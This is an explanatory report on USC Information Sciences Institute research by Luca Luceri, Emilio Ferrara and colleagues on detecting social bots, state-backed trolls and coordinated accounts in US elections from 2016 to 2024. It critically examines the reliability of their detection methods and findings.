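# Luca Luceri, Emilio Ferrara and the USC Information Sciences Institute's Research on Election Manipulation

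## Who is Luca Luceri, and what had he and Ferrara's group found by the 2020 election?

Luca Luceri is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California's (USC) Information Sciences Institute (ISI). He studies how governments and other organised groups use fake or automated social media accounts to steer political debate, and he develops methods for finding those accounts. He has done much of this work with Emilio Ferrara. Between them, and with various co-authors, they have published on US elections from 2016 to 2024.

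Luceri finished his doctorate at the University of Bern in 2020 and then worked at a Swiss university of applied sciences, according to ISSNAF's *Luca Luceri* (2024), a profile by a foundation for Italian scholars in North America. He became a postdoctoral fellow at ISI in 2022 and is now a research assistant professor and lead scientist. His staff page, USC Information Sciences Institute's *Luca Luceri*, also lists him as co-principal investigator at ISI for INCAS, a programme through which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds tools to detect and track geopolitical influence campaigns. Ferrara is a professor of computer science and communication and leads a research team at ISI, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Emilio Ferrara*.

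Luceri and Ferrara began publishing together in 2019, before Luceri started his job. He was then a doctoral student in Switzerland with a second affiliation at ISI. Two of the best-known results from "the USC group" are not Luceri's, and one of his own papers from the period has no USC author.

### Four terms

A bot is a social media account that software controls wholly or partly. A simple bot searches Twitter for a phrase and retweets the results. A troll, in this research, is an account that people run covertly for a state or another sponsor, like the accounts that staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency ran before the 2016 election. An information operation is the organised campaign behind such accounts. The usual example is the agency's whole effort to sow division among American voters.

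Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while hiding who they are or that they are connected. On TikTok, for example, accounts in influence campaigns duplicated one another's content and used synthetic voices (Luceri, 2025). The categories overlap, since one operation can use both bots and trolls, but many bots belong to no operation.

### 2016: an estimate of 400,000 bots

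Bessi and Ferrara published the first widely reported estimate before Luceri was involved. For *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016), they collected about 20 million tweets from 2.8 million accounts in the weeks before the vote. They estimated that about 400,000 of the accounts, nearly 15%, were bots and produced about 19% of the tweets.

The estimate depends on BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, a machine-learning classifier that scores how automated an account looks using over a thousand features, such as how often it posts and whether its profile is still the default one. Twitter's limits on data requests prevented Bessi and Ferrara from scoring every account, so they scored the 50,000 most active, counted 7,183 with a score above 0.5, and scaled up to the whole population. Scaling up this way is shaky because the most active accounts are also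 the most likely to look automated. In Luceri's later data on 2018, 38% of very active accounts were classified as bots, compared with 17% of ordinary ones. If 2016 was similar, the estimate of 400,000 is too high.

Ferrara (2019) noted in *Bots, elections, and social media* that humans and bots retweeted each other at about the same rate, though humans replied far more to other humans than to bots.

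The 2016 paper did not identify who ran the bots. USC's own article at the time, *Fake Tweets, Real Consequences* (Ballon, 2016), relayed a warning that it is often impossible to tell who creates them. Four years later, a USC press release, *Election 2020 chatter on Twitter busy with bots and conspiracy theorists* (2020), described the same bots as foreign-operated and mostly Russian, though the 2016 study contains no evidence for that.

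### 2018: partisan bots, and bots that changed their habits

Luceri's part in this research starts with the 2018 midterms. For *Red Bots Do It Better*, Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) gathered 2.6 million tweets by 997,406 users over 42 days around election day. They scored the accounts with Botometer, a bot-detection tool, and set the cut-off at 0.3 rather than 0.5 because the tool's makers had recalibrated its scale. They classified 21.1% of the accounts as bots, and these accounts had posted 30.6% of the tweets.

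The team then labelled 38,920 accounts as liberal or conservative based on the news outlets those accounts linked to. They used the retweet network to infer labels for the other accounts, assuming that people mostly retweet their own side. When they hid some of the known labels and tried to recover them, precision (the share of assigned labels that were right) and recall (the share of each camp the method found) were both about 0.89.

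Conservative bots were fewer than liberal ones, 49,488 against 82,118, but each posted about twice as much. To compare how well they did, the authors set each side's bots against humans of the same leaning:

| Measure | Liberal bots | Conservative bots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human retweets that went to bot tweets | 14.1% | 25.6% |
| Share of human replies that went to bot tweets | 4.5% | 15.5% |
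| Share of all human activity that involved bots | 12.3% | 23.2% |
| Share of bot tweets that at least one human retweeted | 35.3% | 35.0% |

The paper concludes that conservative bots were more effective. The last row makes that less clear, because a single bot tweet had the same chance of a human retweet on either side. Volume may explain much of the retweet gap, since conservative bots wrote about 43% of all the tweets on their side and liberal bots about 23% on theirs, nearly the same ratio as between the two retweet figures. The gap in replies is bigger than volume would explain. "Effective" here means only that humans reacted, because none of the four measures covers what anyone believed or how they voted.

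A second paper, *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019), followed almost 245,000 accounts that took part in the Twitter debate during both the 2016 and 2018 elections, about 31,000 of them bots. By 2018 the bots had changed how much and when they posted in ways that made them look more like people, which the researchers interpreted as an effort to escape detection. Because the sample included only accounts active in both elections, it excluded any crude bots that Twitter removed in between, so these 31,000 may not be representative of bots in general.

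### Finding trolls from what they seem to want

Because bot detectors look for automation and trolls are people, Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020) tried a different method in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They identified trolls from a list of 2,752 Twitter accounts that the US Congress had tied to the Internet Research Agency. They had tweets from 1,148 of these, and kept only accounts with at least ten posts of their own and at least ten appearances in other people's posts. That left 342 trolls and 1,981 ordinary users who had tweeted about the 2016 election.

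They first tried grouping accounts by their sequences of actions alone (tweet, retweet, reply, mention). Trolls made up 14 to 17% of four of the resulting clusters and 5% of the fifth, so the clusters did little to separate trolls from other accounts.

The second attempt added the reactions each account received. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given the rewards and learns how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and infers which rewards would explain them. The researchers used a very simple model of Twitter. At each step, an account is in one of three states: someone has just retweeted it, someone has just replied to or mentioned it, or nobody has reacted. It then takes one of four actions: post something original, retweet, reply or mention, or stay silent. This gives twelve combinations of state and action.

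For each account, the algorithm estimates a reward for each combination of state and action. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum, R = θᵀf, where f records which state and action occurred and the weights θ show how much each one counts for that account. The algorithm searches for rewards that would make the account's actual history likely. A high reward for posting something original after being retweeted means the account behaves as though it finds that move worthwhile. The twelve rewards, without any of the text people wrote, then go into an ordinary classifier, which learns to separate trolls from users.

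The best version reached an AUC of 89.1%, meaning it ranks a random troll as more troll-like than a random user about 89% of the time. It correctly identified 79.5% of trolls and 83.2% of users. The rewards also make some intuitive sense. Trolls kept posting original material whatever response they got, while ordinary users seemed to care more about being retweeted.

Luceri and colleagues describe the classifier as cautious about accusing innocent users. That holds for the balanced samples they tested on, which had about as many users as trolls. At the same rates, the classifier would catch about 272 of the 342 trolls in the full set and wrongly flag about 333 of the 1,981 users. Trolls make up far less than one in seven accounts on Twitter, so the ratio of wrongly flagged users to caught trolls would be far worse there. The researchers point out that they had only one campaign to test on,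 and that trolls could learn to imitate ordinary users, though doing so would hinder their mission somewhat.

### 2020: two studies that are easy to mix up

A week before the 2020 election, the journal *First Monday* published *Characterizing social media manipulation in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, by Ferrara, Chang, Chen, Muric and Patel. Luceri was not an author. The five researchers drew on more than 240 million election tweets from 20 June to 9 September 2020, part of a collection that the group also released to other researchers.

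*Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a chapter by an overlapping team, explains how the study defined a bot. The researchers had Botometer scores for 32% of the users. They called the top tenth of scores "bots" and the bottom tenth "humans", and left out everyone in between. This is reasonable for comparing two clearly different groups, but it can't show how common bots were, because the researchers fixed the share at a tenth in advance.

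The hashtags that bots used most included several from QAnon, the far-right conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of child traffickers. One QAnon slogan appeared in over 600,000 tweets from 140,000 users. About 13% of accounts that endorsed some conspiracy theory were likely bots, compared with 5% of accounts that never did. Almost a quarter of users who mostly endorsed right-leaning media were likely to share conspiracy stories, compared with about 2% of those who mostly endorsed left-leaning media.

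The study also found echo chambers, groups in which people mostly hear their own side. More than 80% of retweets stayed within one political camp. Ferrara told USC that bots "exacerbate the consumption of content within the same political chamber". The study found that bots retweeted humans of their own camp, but it didn't measure whether this narrowed what people read.

USC reported that right-leaning accounts outnumbered left-leaning ones 4 to 1 among bots and 2 to 1 among humans, but the counts in Chang and colleagues give ratios of nearly 5 to 1 and over 3 to 1. Those counts also include about a hundred times as many humans as bots, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that takes equal tenths from the two ends of a list. Both sources show more right-leaning than left-leaning accounts, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

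Chang and colleagues see a shift from foreign interference in 2016 to domestic manipulation in 2020, when, in their view, bots mattered less than people who organised themselves around extreme ideas. Botometer scores can't establish whether manipulation was foreign or domestic, since they measure automation, not nationality.

Luceri's own paper from that autumn, *Down the bot hole* (Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano, 2020), came out just before the presidential vote. It discusses that vote but analyzes tweets about the midterms, posted from December 2017 to December 2018. The researchers took 98 million tweets by 943,000 accounts that Luceri's earlier work had classified, about 20% of them as bots. They called an account hyperactive if it averaged more than one election tweet a day and had been active for more than a day. The 9% of accounts that qualified wrote 72% of the tweets.

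The paper focuses on 19,000 hyperactive bots that joined the debate by early February 2018 and posted 30.6 million tweets, 31% of the total. Hyperactive bots as a whole pushed 62% of the QAnon material. About a third of human retweets were of bot posts. About 16,000 of the 19,000 bots were active again in the 2020 election debate.

Luceri and colleagues find this last figure alarming because they see it as evidence that bots can operate for years without getting caught. But an account that posts about politics every day for years, and that Twitter never suspends, might instead belong to a person who is very interested in politics.

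### How many of the bots were people?

That possibility is the main objection to all the bot counts above. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to identify as human or bot: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, self-declared bots, and a set that Botometer's makers had labelled by hand. They scored 4,134 accounts repeatedly over three months. The overall AUC was 0.85, below the 0.94 that the makers had reported. It was 0.93 for distinguishing American politicians from bots, but only 0.76 for distinguishing German politicians from German bots. Scores also changed over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one week and as a human the next.

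When bots are rare, a larger share of the accounts a classifier flags are human. Suppose 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of humans. It flags 120 bots and 85 people, so about four in ten of the accounts it flags are human. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data to contain 15% bots, precision averaged over the possible cut-offs was about 0.50. Researchers also have to choose a cut-off, and the studies Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite used values from 0.25 to 0.76.

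Bot researchers can reply that Botometer's makers warned against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot, so part of the fault lies with the tool's users. Ferrara is one of those users, and he also helped create it. The tool has also improved. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a later study of Twitter bots during the pandemic, cites an AUC of 0.99 for version 4, though it acknowledges that the tool still misclassifies some accounts. But the election studies used earlier versions, and even a tool with a high AUC can flag many humans as bots when bots are rare.

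Luceri and colleagues checked the bot scores themselves by comparing 38,000 accounts that Twitter had suspended with 22,700 verified ones. More than half of the suspended accounts scored above 0.15, against about a fifth of the verified accounts. This gives the scores some support, but 0.15 is only half the cut-off in *Red Bots Do It Better*, and Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons besides automation. A classifier may also be especially likely to mistake unusually active people for bots. The comparisons between groups in these papers are probably more reliable than the headline percentages, provided the errors don't fall more heavily on one group.

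By 2020 researchers were already moving away from judging accounts one at a time. The computer scientist Stefano Cresci, whose survey Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite, found that many newer methods are designed to detect suspicious groups instead. Luceri's results also support this approach. The bots he followed had come to be active at the same hours as humans, and the Russian trolls were human to begin with, so a test for automation would miss many of the accounts that matter most in an information operation. Automation is also a poor indicator of deceit, since a bot can be harmless. A hundred accounts that keep sharing the same obscure links within minutes of one another are suspicious whether people or bots run them, and Luceri and Ferrara next turned to similarity networks, which are used to find that kind of pattern.

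## How does the group detect coordinated accounts, and how reliable is the method?

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) sets out the detection method that the group's later work builds on. The method is based on the assumption that people who act independently rarely behave alike in detail. It connects accounts that do behave alike, identifies those at the centre of the resulting network, and flags them as probable IO drivers, or accounts that help run an information operation.

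### From tweets to a similarity network

The researchers look for five kinds of similar behaviour, which they call traces:

- **Co-retweet:** accounts retweet the same tweets.
- **Co-URL:** accounts share the same URLs.
- **Hashtag sequence:** accounts use the same hashtags in the same order.
- **Fast retweet:** accounts retweet the same users within seconds of the original post.
- **Text similarity:** accounts post tweets with very similar wording.

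Take URLs as the example. Two accounts that share an obscure URL are more suspicious than two that share a front-page news story, so the method gives rare URLs more weight. This weighting is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). There are several variants. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, a later paper that Luceri co-wrote, use this one:

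x(a, j) = c(a, j) · ln(1 + N / n(j))

Here c(a, j) is the number of times account a shared URL j, n(j) is the number of accounts that shared it, and N is the total number of accounts. Among 1,000 accounts, a URL that two of them shared gets a weight of 6.2, and a URL that 500 shared gets 1.1.

Each account is now a long list of weights. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

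s(a, b) = Σⱼ x(a, j) · x(b, j) / ( √Σⱼ x(a, j)² · √Σⱼ x(b, j)² )

The similarity between two accounts is 0 if they have no URLs in common, and 1 if they share the same URLs in the same proportions. Suppose each account has shared one rare URL and one popular one, with the weights above. Their similarity is 0.97 if they have only the rare URL in common and 0.03 if they have only the popular one in common.

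The similarity network links every pair of accounts with a cosine similarity above zero and weights the link by that similarity. The procedure is the same for retweets, hashtag sequences and fast retweets. For text, a language model turns each tweet into a vector, and the network links two accounts if they posted at least one pair of tweets with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more within a one-year window.

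### Central accounts instead of strong links

Earlier researchers kept only the strongest links, for instance the top 0.5%, and treated any account that still had a link as coordinated. This method can miss a group whose members are only moderately similar.

In a hypothetical set of seven accounts, five have a similarity of 0.6 with one another. The other two have a similarity of 0.95 with each other and none with the five. A filter that removes links below 0.9 keeps only the pair, who might just be friends who read the same news site.

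Luceri and colleagues use eigenvector centrality instead. An account's score is proportional to the total score of its neighbours:

v(i) = (1/λ) · Σⱼ A(i, j) · v(j)

A(i, j) is 1 if accounts i and j have a link and 0 if they don't, and λ is the largest number for which the equations have a non-zero solution. In the example λ is 4, because each of the five accounts has four neighbours. By the usual convention, the squares of the scores add up to 1, so each of the five gets 1/√5, or about 0.447. Non-zero scores for the pair would require λ = 1, so both of its accounts score 0. Pruning removes the low-scoring accounts and keeps the five.

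Eigenvector centrality can also miss a second campaign. If four more accounts were similar to one another but had no links to the first five, they would also score 0. Real networks rarely split so cleanly, but *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), which merged similarity networks in a similar way, found 542 apparently coordinated accounts in eleven separate components. Eigenvector centrality on that network would put all the weight on one component and miss the other ten.

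### Merging the five networks

Luceri told Chan, in the USC news article *Detecting Influence Campaigns on X with AI and Network Science*, that campaigns from Cuba and Venezuela relied heavily on co-retweeting and Russian ones less so. In the group's data, the co-retweet network contains 94% of Cuban drivers but only 59% of Russian ones. The co-URL network contains 44% of the Cuban drivers and 94% of the Russian ones.

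The researchers therefore merge the five networks into a fused network, which links two accounts if they are linked in any of the five. The fused network contains between 84% and 97% of each country's drivers.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, criticise this kind of rule because campaigns can exploit it. Accounts could do many irrelevant things, such as retweeting random posts, to create meaningless links to ordinary users that would hide the real group. The researchers instead keep each trace in a separate layer. Their benchmark on 26 campaigns does support using several traces, since the results of single-trace methods varied widely and those based on co-retweets failed on Iranian campaigns. The benchmark did not include Luceri's pruning method, so it doesn't show which way of combining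 traces is better.

### The six-country test

Twitter had published tweets from accounts it attributed to state-backed campaigns. Luceri and colleagues used 49 million of these tweets, from campaigns in China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, plus Egypt and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which they treated as one. For comparison, they added about 13 million tweets from ordinary accounts ("control users") that had used the same hashtags in the same periods.

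They report precision (the share of flagged accounts that are drivers), recall (the share of drivers that are flagged) and AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Filtering by link strength performed poorly. With the settings from earlier studies, AUC ranged from 0.47 for text similarity to 0.61 for co-URL. Tuning the settings on the labelled data raised the range to 0.52–0.72. The best cut-off for fast retweets was 60 seconds, whereas earlier work had used 10. Time settings matter for other methods too. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) found that the length of the time window determines which coordination a method can detect.

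Pruning by centrality did better. Average precision rose by 0.42, with similar recall. Chan describes this as 42% higher precision, but it is a rise of 42 percentage points. Average AUC rose by a more modest 0.11. The AUC of pruning varied by country and trace:

| Network | Cuba | Iran | Russia | China | Venezuela | Egypt & UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast retweet | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
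| Co-retweet | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Co-URL | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hashtag sequence | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Text similarity | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Fused | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Fusion adds little when pruning. The fused network averages about 0.83, compared with 0.82 for co-URL alone. Luceri and colleagues argue that the fused network's advantage is consistency across campaigns, but the table only weakly supports this, since the fused network drops to 0.70 for Egypt and the UAE while co-retweet never falls below 0.72.

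Fusion helps more in the supervised version, which learns from accounts that already have labels. The node2vec algorithm takes 16 random walks of 16 steps from each account in the fused network, then gives each account a list of 128 numbers, so that accounts with similar surroundings get similar lists. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, learns to tell drivers from control users by these numbers. The average AUC was 0.94, with a precision of 0.96. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.82, so recall was roughly 0.7. When the researchers put all six countries into one network, precision was 0.95 and recall 0.70.

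These results come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on nine tenths of the accounts and labels the remaining tenth. The test accounts therefore belong to the same campaigns as the training accounts. This is a fair test of finding the rest of a campaign after a platform has caught most of it, but finding a new campaign is harder. The researchers came closer to testing that by training on earlier years and predicting which accounts would join operations later. In that test, precision was nearly perfect, and F1 passed 0.70 by 2017.

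### IOHunter

*IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2024) also uses the text of accounts' posts. A language model turns each account's posts into an average vector, which the system combines with the account's number of links in the fused network. A graph neural network then adjusts each account's representation according to those of its neighbours and classifies the account.

The team compared methods by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for drivers and the F1 for ordinary users. Across six countries, IOHunter scored 0.96, the node2vec classifier 0.88 and centrality pruning 0.75. Using text alone scored 0.86, which means that much of the information useful for detection is in what campaigns write about and how they write it.

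The team also trained IOHunter on five countries and tested it on the sixth, which is closer to what an analyst faces when looking for an unknown campaign. The results were much less even, with macro-F1 scores of 0.91 for Venezuela and 0.90 for Cuba, but 0.73 for Iran and 0.58 for China.

*Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) also applied the node2vec classifier to an Iranian and a Chinese campaign, and got better results from a network that tracks changes over time than from static networks.

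### What 99% precision would mean in practice

Luceri and colleagues recommend pruning with a strict threshold when there are no labels to train on. They report that flagging only accounts with a centrality above 0.01 gives precision above 99%, with an average AUC above 0.70.

AUC doesn't normally depend on a threshold. But if the researchers calculated it from the yes-or-no decisions at that threshold, it is the average of recall and the share of control users the method did not flag. Since the method flagged almost no control users, an AUC of 0.70 would mean a recall of about 0.4, so the strict setting would miss about six in ten drivers.

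Precision would also fall where drivers are rarer, as it does for bot detectors. If the method had a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 99% on the Russian sample of 3,487 drivers and 31,317 control users, it would catch about 1,395 drivers and wrongly flag about 14 control users, or one in 2,200. At the same rates, among 20 drivers and 1,980 ordinary users, it would catch 8 drivers and wrongly flag 0.9 users on average, so precision would fall to about 90%. Among 20 drivers and 19,980 ordinary users, it would still catch 8 drivers but wrongly flag about 9 users.

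The Cuban data may already show this. Pruning has an AUC of 0.97 on that data, but its macro-F1 was only 0.58 when Minici and colleagues ran it on a Cuban network in which 2.3% of accounts were drivers. With so few drivers, the F1 for ordinary users is bound to be high, so the F1 for drivers must have been about 0.2.

The threshold of 0.01 may not work for other networks either. Scores are usually scaled so that their squares add up to 1. In a campaign of 20,000 equally connected accounts, each would therefore score 0.007 and go undetected.

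### Coordinated, or just more active?

All these results depend on Twitter's labels being correct. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter's way of identifying the accounts was opaque. If Twitter looked for accounts that shared the same content, a method based on shared content will do well at finding the same ones. A method also gets no credit for finding drivers that Twitter missed.

A more serious problem is that the researchers had far less data on the control users than on the drivers. Twitter released every tweet the drivers had posted, while the researchers collected at most 100 tweets per control user. In the Cuban data, this comes to about 9,500 tweets per driver and fewer than 50 per control user. An account with thousands of tweets has far more chances to have something in common with another account.

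To measure how much similarity comes from activity alone, Silva and colleagues estimated how similar two accounts would be if each shared as many items as it really did but picked them at random, with popular items more likely to come up. In the Cuban data, the typical hashtag similarity expected by chance for two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500. Two pairs of Cuban accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, but chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

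When the team ranked accounts by how surprising their similarities were, the best version had an average AUC of about 0.75 over nine campaigns. The AUC was near 1 for a Venezuelan campaign and 0.34 for an Iranian one. Ranking by eigenvector centrality gave 0.22 on the same Iranian campaign, so ordinary users usually looked more suspicious than drivers. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* lists the same numbers of Iranian drivers and control users (209 and 16,885) and reports an AUC of 0.77 for the fused network. The comparison is rough because Silva and colleagues ranked only the accounts with enough activity, but it suggests that some of the earlier success came from how much data each group of accounts had.

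Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Across 26 campaigns and seven types of action, they tested whether pairs of accounts acted closer together in time than chance would explain. The methods that corrected least for ordinary timing patterns recovered the campaigns best. The researchers see this as a sign of a sampling artefact in the data. They also found unusually dense clusters in nearly every network, including networks where the dense cluster was not the campaign.

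Their results only partly support Luceri's approach. They also selected accounts with the leading eigenvector, and on single traces this beat 20 earlier methods, although they gave it the number of accounts to find. But when they pooled all seven types of action, the median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the definition of chance, and most of the accounts it selected were control users. This doesn't refute the fused network, because their networks measure timing and Luceri's mostly measure shared content, but it does mean that a dense centre in a merged network is not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

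### Do states coordinate with each other?

Control users also changed the answer to whether states coordinate their information operations with each other. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) mapped the retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts that Twitter had tied to different governments. It reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among thirteen states. In one case study, 56 Cuban and 62 Venezuelan accounts interacted 6,469 times, and some of the accounts belonged to named teams with self-declared leaders. In another, 329 Iranian accounts interacted with 54 Russian ones, mostly by retweeting them.

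Wang and colleagues stated that they assumed every interaction between two state-backed accounts was coordinated, and they called for studies comparing such interactions with ordinary promotion.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, with Luceri and Ferrara among the authors, made a comparison of this kind using 26 campaigns and matching control users. They looked at retweets and replies between countries and at five kinds of similarity. For retweets and replies, they gave each user a score:

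score = (S / T) · (S / P)

S is how often the user retweeted or replied to accounts from the other country, T is the user's total number of retweets or replies, and P is the number of original posts from the other country. If 10 of a user's 100 retweets were of accounts from a country with 1,000 original posts, the score would be 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The score accounts for the tendency of busy users and large campaigns to interact more often.

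The researchers then used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether drivers tend to rank above control users. They ran 197 tests and found no pair with a significant difference. Egypt-UAE and Qatar had looked suspicious in the raw totals, but the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. If drivers were no different from control users, gaps at least this large would appear almost half the time.

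The control users, ordinary people discussing the same topics, interacted across borders in much the same way as these countries' accounts. The retweets and replies between those accounts look like collusion only when control users are left out of the comparison. Some of the contact may have been hostile, since the Egypt-UAE operation targeted Qatar. Drivers scored higher than control users in nine pairs, and neither of Wang and colleagues' case studies is among them.

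This undercuts the 2023 claim, but Luceri went further in USC Viterbi's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025), saying the analysis "demonstrates that no country or state is coordinating with other states". A test that finds no significant difference doesn't demonstrate that there is none. Some groups were small (29 accounts for Qatar and 11 for Bangladesh), and a few colluding accounts in a large campaign might barely change the overall ranking. The control users came from hashtag searches, which Pantè and colleagues say could be too broad or too narrow.

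The test also left out Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Uganda, six of Wang and colleagues' thirteen states. Both studies merged Egypt with the UAE. Wang and colleagues did so because Twitter had attributed much of the activity to one operation managed from both countries, which looks like cross-border cooperation. Luceri's other remark to USC Viterbi, that people from different states can talk to each other without coordinating, fits the evidence better.

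## What did the group report about the 2024 election?

In the summer of 2024, Ferrara and Luceri launched the 2024 Election Integrity Initiative to look for manipulation of online debate while the presidential campaign was under way. *The 2024 Election Integrity Initiative* (Lee, 2024), a USC news article, describes a core of about a dozen researchers and as many student volunteers, working from Ferrara's research group, the HUMANS Lab. By October, the project's credits listed 28 students, eight of them undergraduates. The team planned to collect posts from X, TikTok, Telegram, Reddit and smaller forums, share the data, and publish findings as quick memos instead of waiting a year or more for peer review.

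Luceri told Lee in August that the election "could have even more malicious activity" than earlier ones, because manipulators could now use generative AI instead of bots that only retweeted. Luceri said one aim was to hold platforms accountable and alert regulators.

### A network of 34 accounts on X

The initiative published its first network of suspicious accounts just before the vote, in the journal *First Monday*. Minici and Cinus wrote the study, *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (2024), with Luceri and Ferrara. They collected 17.8 million posts by 2.7 million X users from May to July 2024. They then linked accounts that had shared the same URLs in May and kept those above the 99th percentile of eigenvector centrality, which left 34 accounts. A percentile cut-off selects some accounts from any network, whether or not it contains a campaign, so the case against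 these 34 depends on what the researchers found by examining them.

The group reported that the 34 accounts promoted Donald Trump and six websites that posed as news outlets, four of which were copies of one another under different names. The copied sites carried the logo of a YouTube channel that two of the accounts advertised in their profiles. Fifteen of the accounts had the same profile sentence, with the same misspelling, "clik", inviting people tired of fake news to follow a link. Four accounts posted images that two reviewers judged to be AI-made, mocking Joe Biden as weak and showing Trump as powerful. The team then added six accounts that shared links in much the same way in June and July, for a total of 40. By 25 October, X had suspended eight of the original 34 and restricted two.

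This is good evidence that the accounts secretly worked together, but Minici and colleagues did not identify a sponsor. The network could have belonged to a government, a group of Trump supporters, or someone earning money from clicks on sensational headlines.

It's harder to tell how far the network reached. Its accounts posted about 15,500 links to the six sites, equal to less than 0.1% of the posts collected. The researchers also report that over 500 accounts had shared the sites by 1 July, and that shares averaged 5,600 a day before settling at about 1,000. These daily figures don't fit the researchers' ranking of the most-shared sites in the collection. Fox News came first with 43,964 links over three months, CNN came tenth with 13,241, and none of the six sites made the list. At 5,600 shares a day, the six together would have passed Fox News's three-month total in eight days, so the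 daily figures may count something other than links in the collected posts. Even if the figures are correct, 5,600 daily shares from some 500 accounts is about eleven each, which looks more like a small set of very active accounts, perhaps including some that the method missed, than a wide audience.

In Lee (2024), *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, published four days before the vote, Luceri said that coordinated activity could create "an illusion of public consensus" and might affect how people vote. These claims went beyond the study, which tested neither possibility.

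### Coordination across three platforms

In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, a 2024 paper for the 2025 Web Conference, Cinus, Luceri, Minici and Ferrara extended the search to Facebook and Telegram. They used posts from May and June 2024 by 178,379 X accounts, 15,537 Telegram channels and 6,137 Facebook pages and groups.

The researchers again linked accounts that shared the same URLs, but they chose the cut-offs differently. They filtered out both weak links and accounts with low centrality, and used network density to set the two thresholds. Density is the share of possible links that exist. For example, five accounts form ten pairs, so nine links among them give a density of 0.9. The team tried many combinations of the two filters, measured the density of the sparsest group left each time, and looked for a sudden jump. They took a jump as a sign that the filters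 had removed chance similarities and left only tightly connected groups.

| Platform | Weakest links removed | Least central accounts removed | Lowest density before the jump | Lowest density after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 50% | 45% | 0.73–0.80 | 0.90 |
| X | 85% | 99% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Telegram | 99% | 99% | 0.18 | 0.87 |

The researchers chose these settings by inspection and left a more quantitative rule for later work. On labelled data from 26 past campaigns, their method had a precision above 0.9 but a recall of about 0.1, so it missed about nine in ten IO drivers.

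With this method, the team found 19 accounts on X that mostly shared Fox News links and 33 channels on Telegram, many of them devoted to conspiracy theories about vaccines and 5G. The Telegram channels linked most often to Ruptly, a video service owned by the Russian state broadcaster RT (2,117 links), and to RT itself (1,941). When the team also connected accounts across platforms, most of the new connections were between Telegram and X, and the Facebook pages stayed largely separate.

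Cinus and colleagues present the Russian links as evidence of potential foreign interference, but sharing Russian state media doesn't show that Russia directs the person sharing it. The same channels posted 1,159 links to the *Daily Mail*, which isn't evidence that the British newspaper runs them. People who distrust Western governments and mainstream news have their own reasons to share RT. Russian direction is possible, since the US government said in September 2024 that Russian state media had recruited influencers, but showing it would require evidence such as payments, instructions or shared administrators.

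The researchers also say that coordinated accounts promoted Russian outlets on both Telegram and X, but their numbers give little support for the claim about X. The combined network's total for Ruptly is 2,117 links, the same as for the Telegram channels alone, and the five other Russian sites they list add only 19.

In a separate search, the researchers looked for accounts that posted very similar text within a day of each other. They flagged 57 Telegram channels, 221 X accounts and 16 Facebook accounts. The Telegram channels stood out most, with 1.66% of their content containing a term associated with QAnon, compared with 0.12% for other channels. The X accounts discussed Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s candidacy, a Democratic primary in New York and border security, and three of the researchers found no conspiracy content in the typical posts. Those posts take opposite sides on several subjects,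 as one would expect from people arguing about the same news.

All 16 Facebook accounts belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network that operates openly. A broadcaster that posts the same clip on several of its own pages is coordinating, but it isn't hiding anything. The Facebook pages found by the link search were also fairly open, since many had ties to a named activist, Peter Boykin, and the group Gays for Trump. The method measures how similar accounts are, not whether they conceal their connection. The paper's label for everything it flags, "coordinated inauthentic activity", is therefore too broad.

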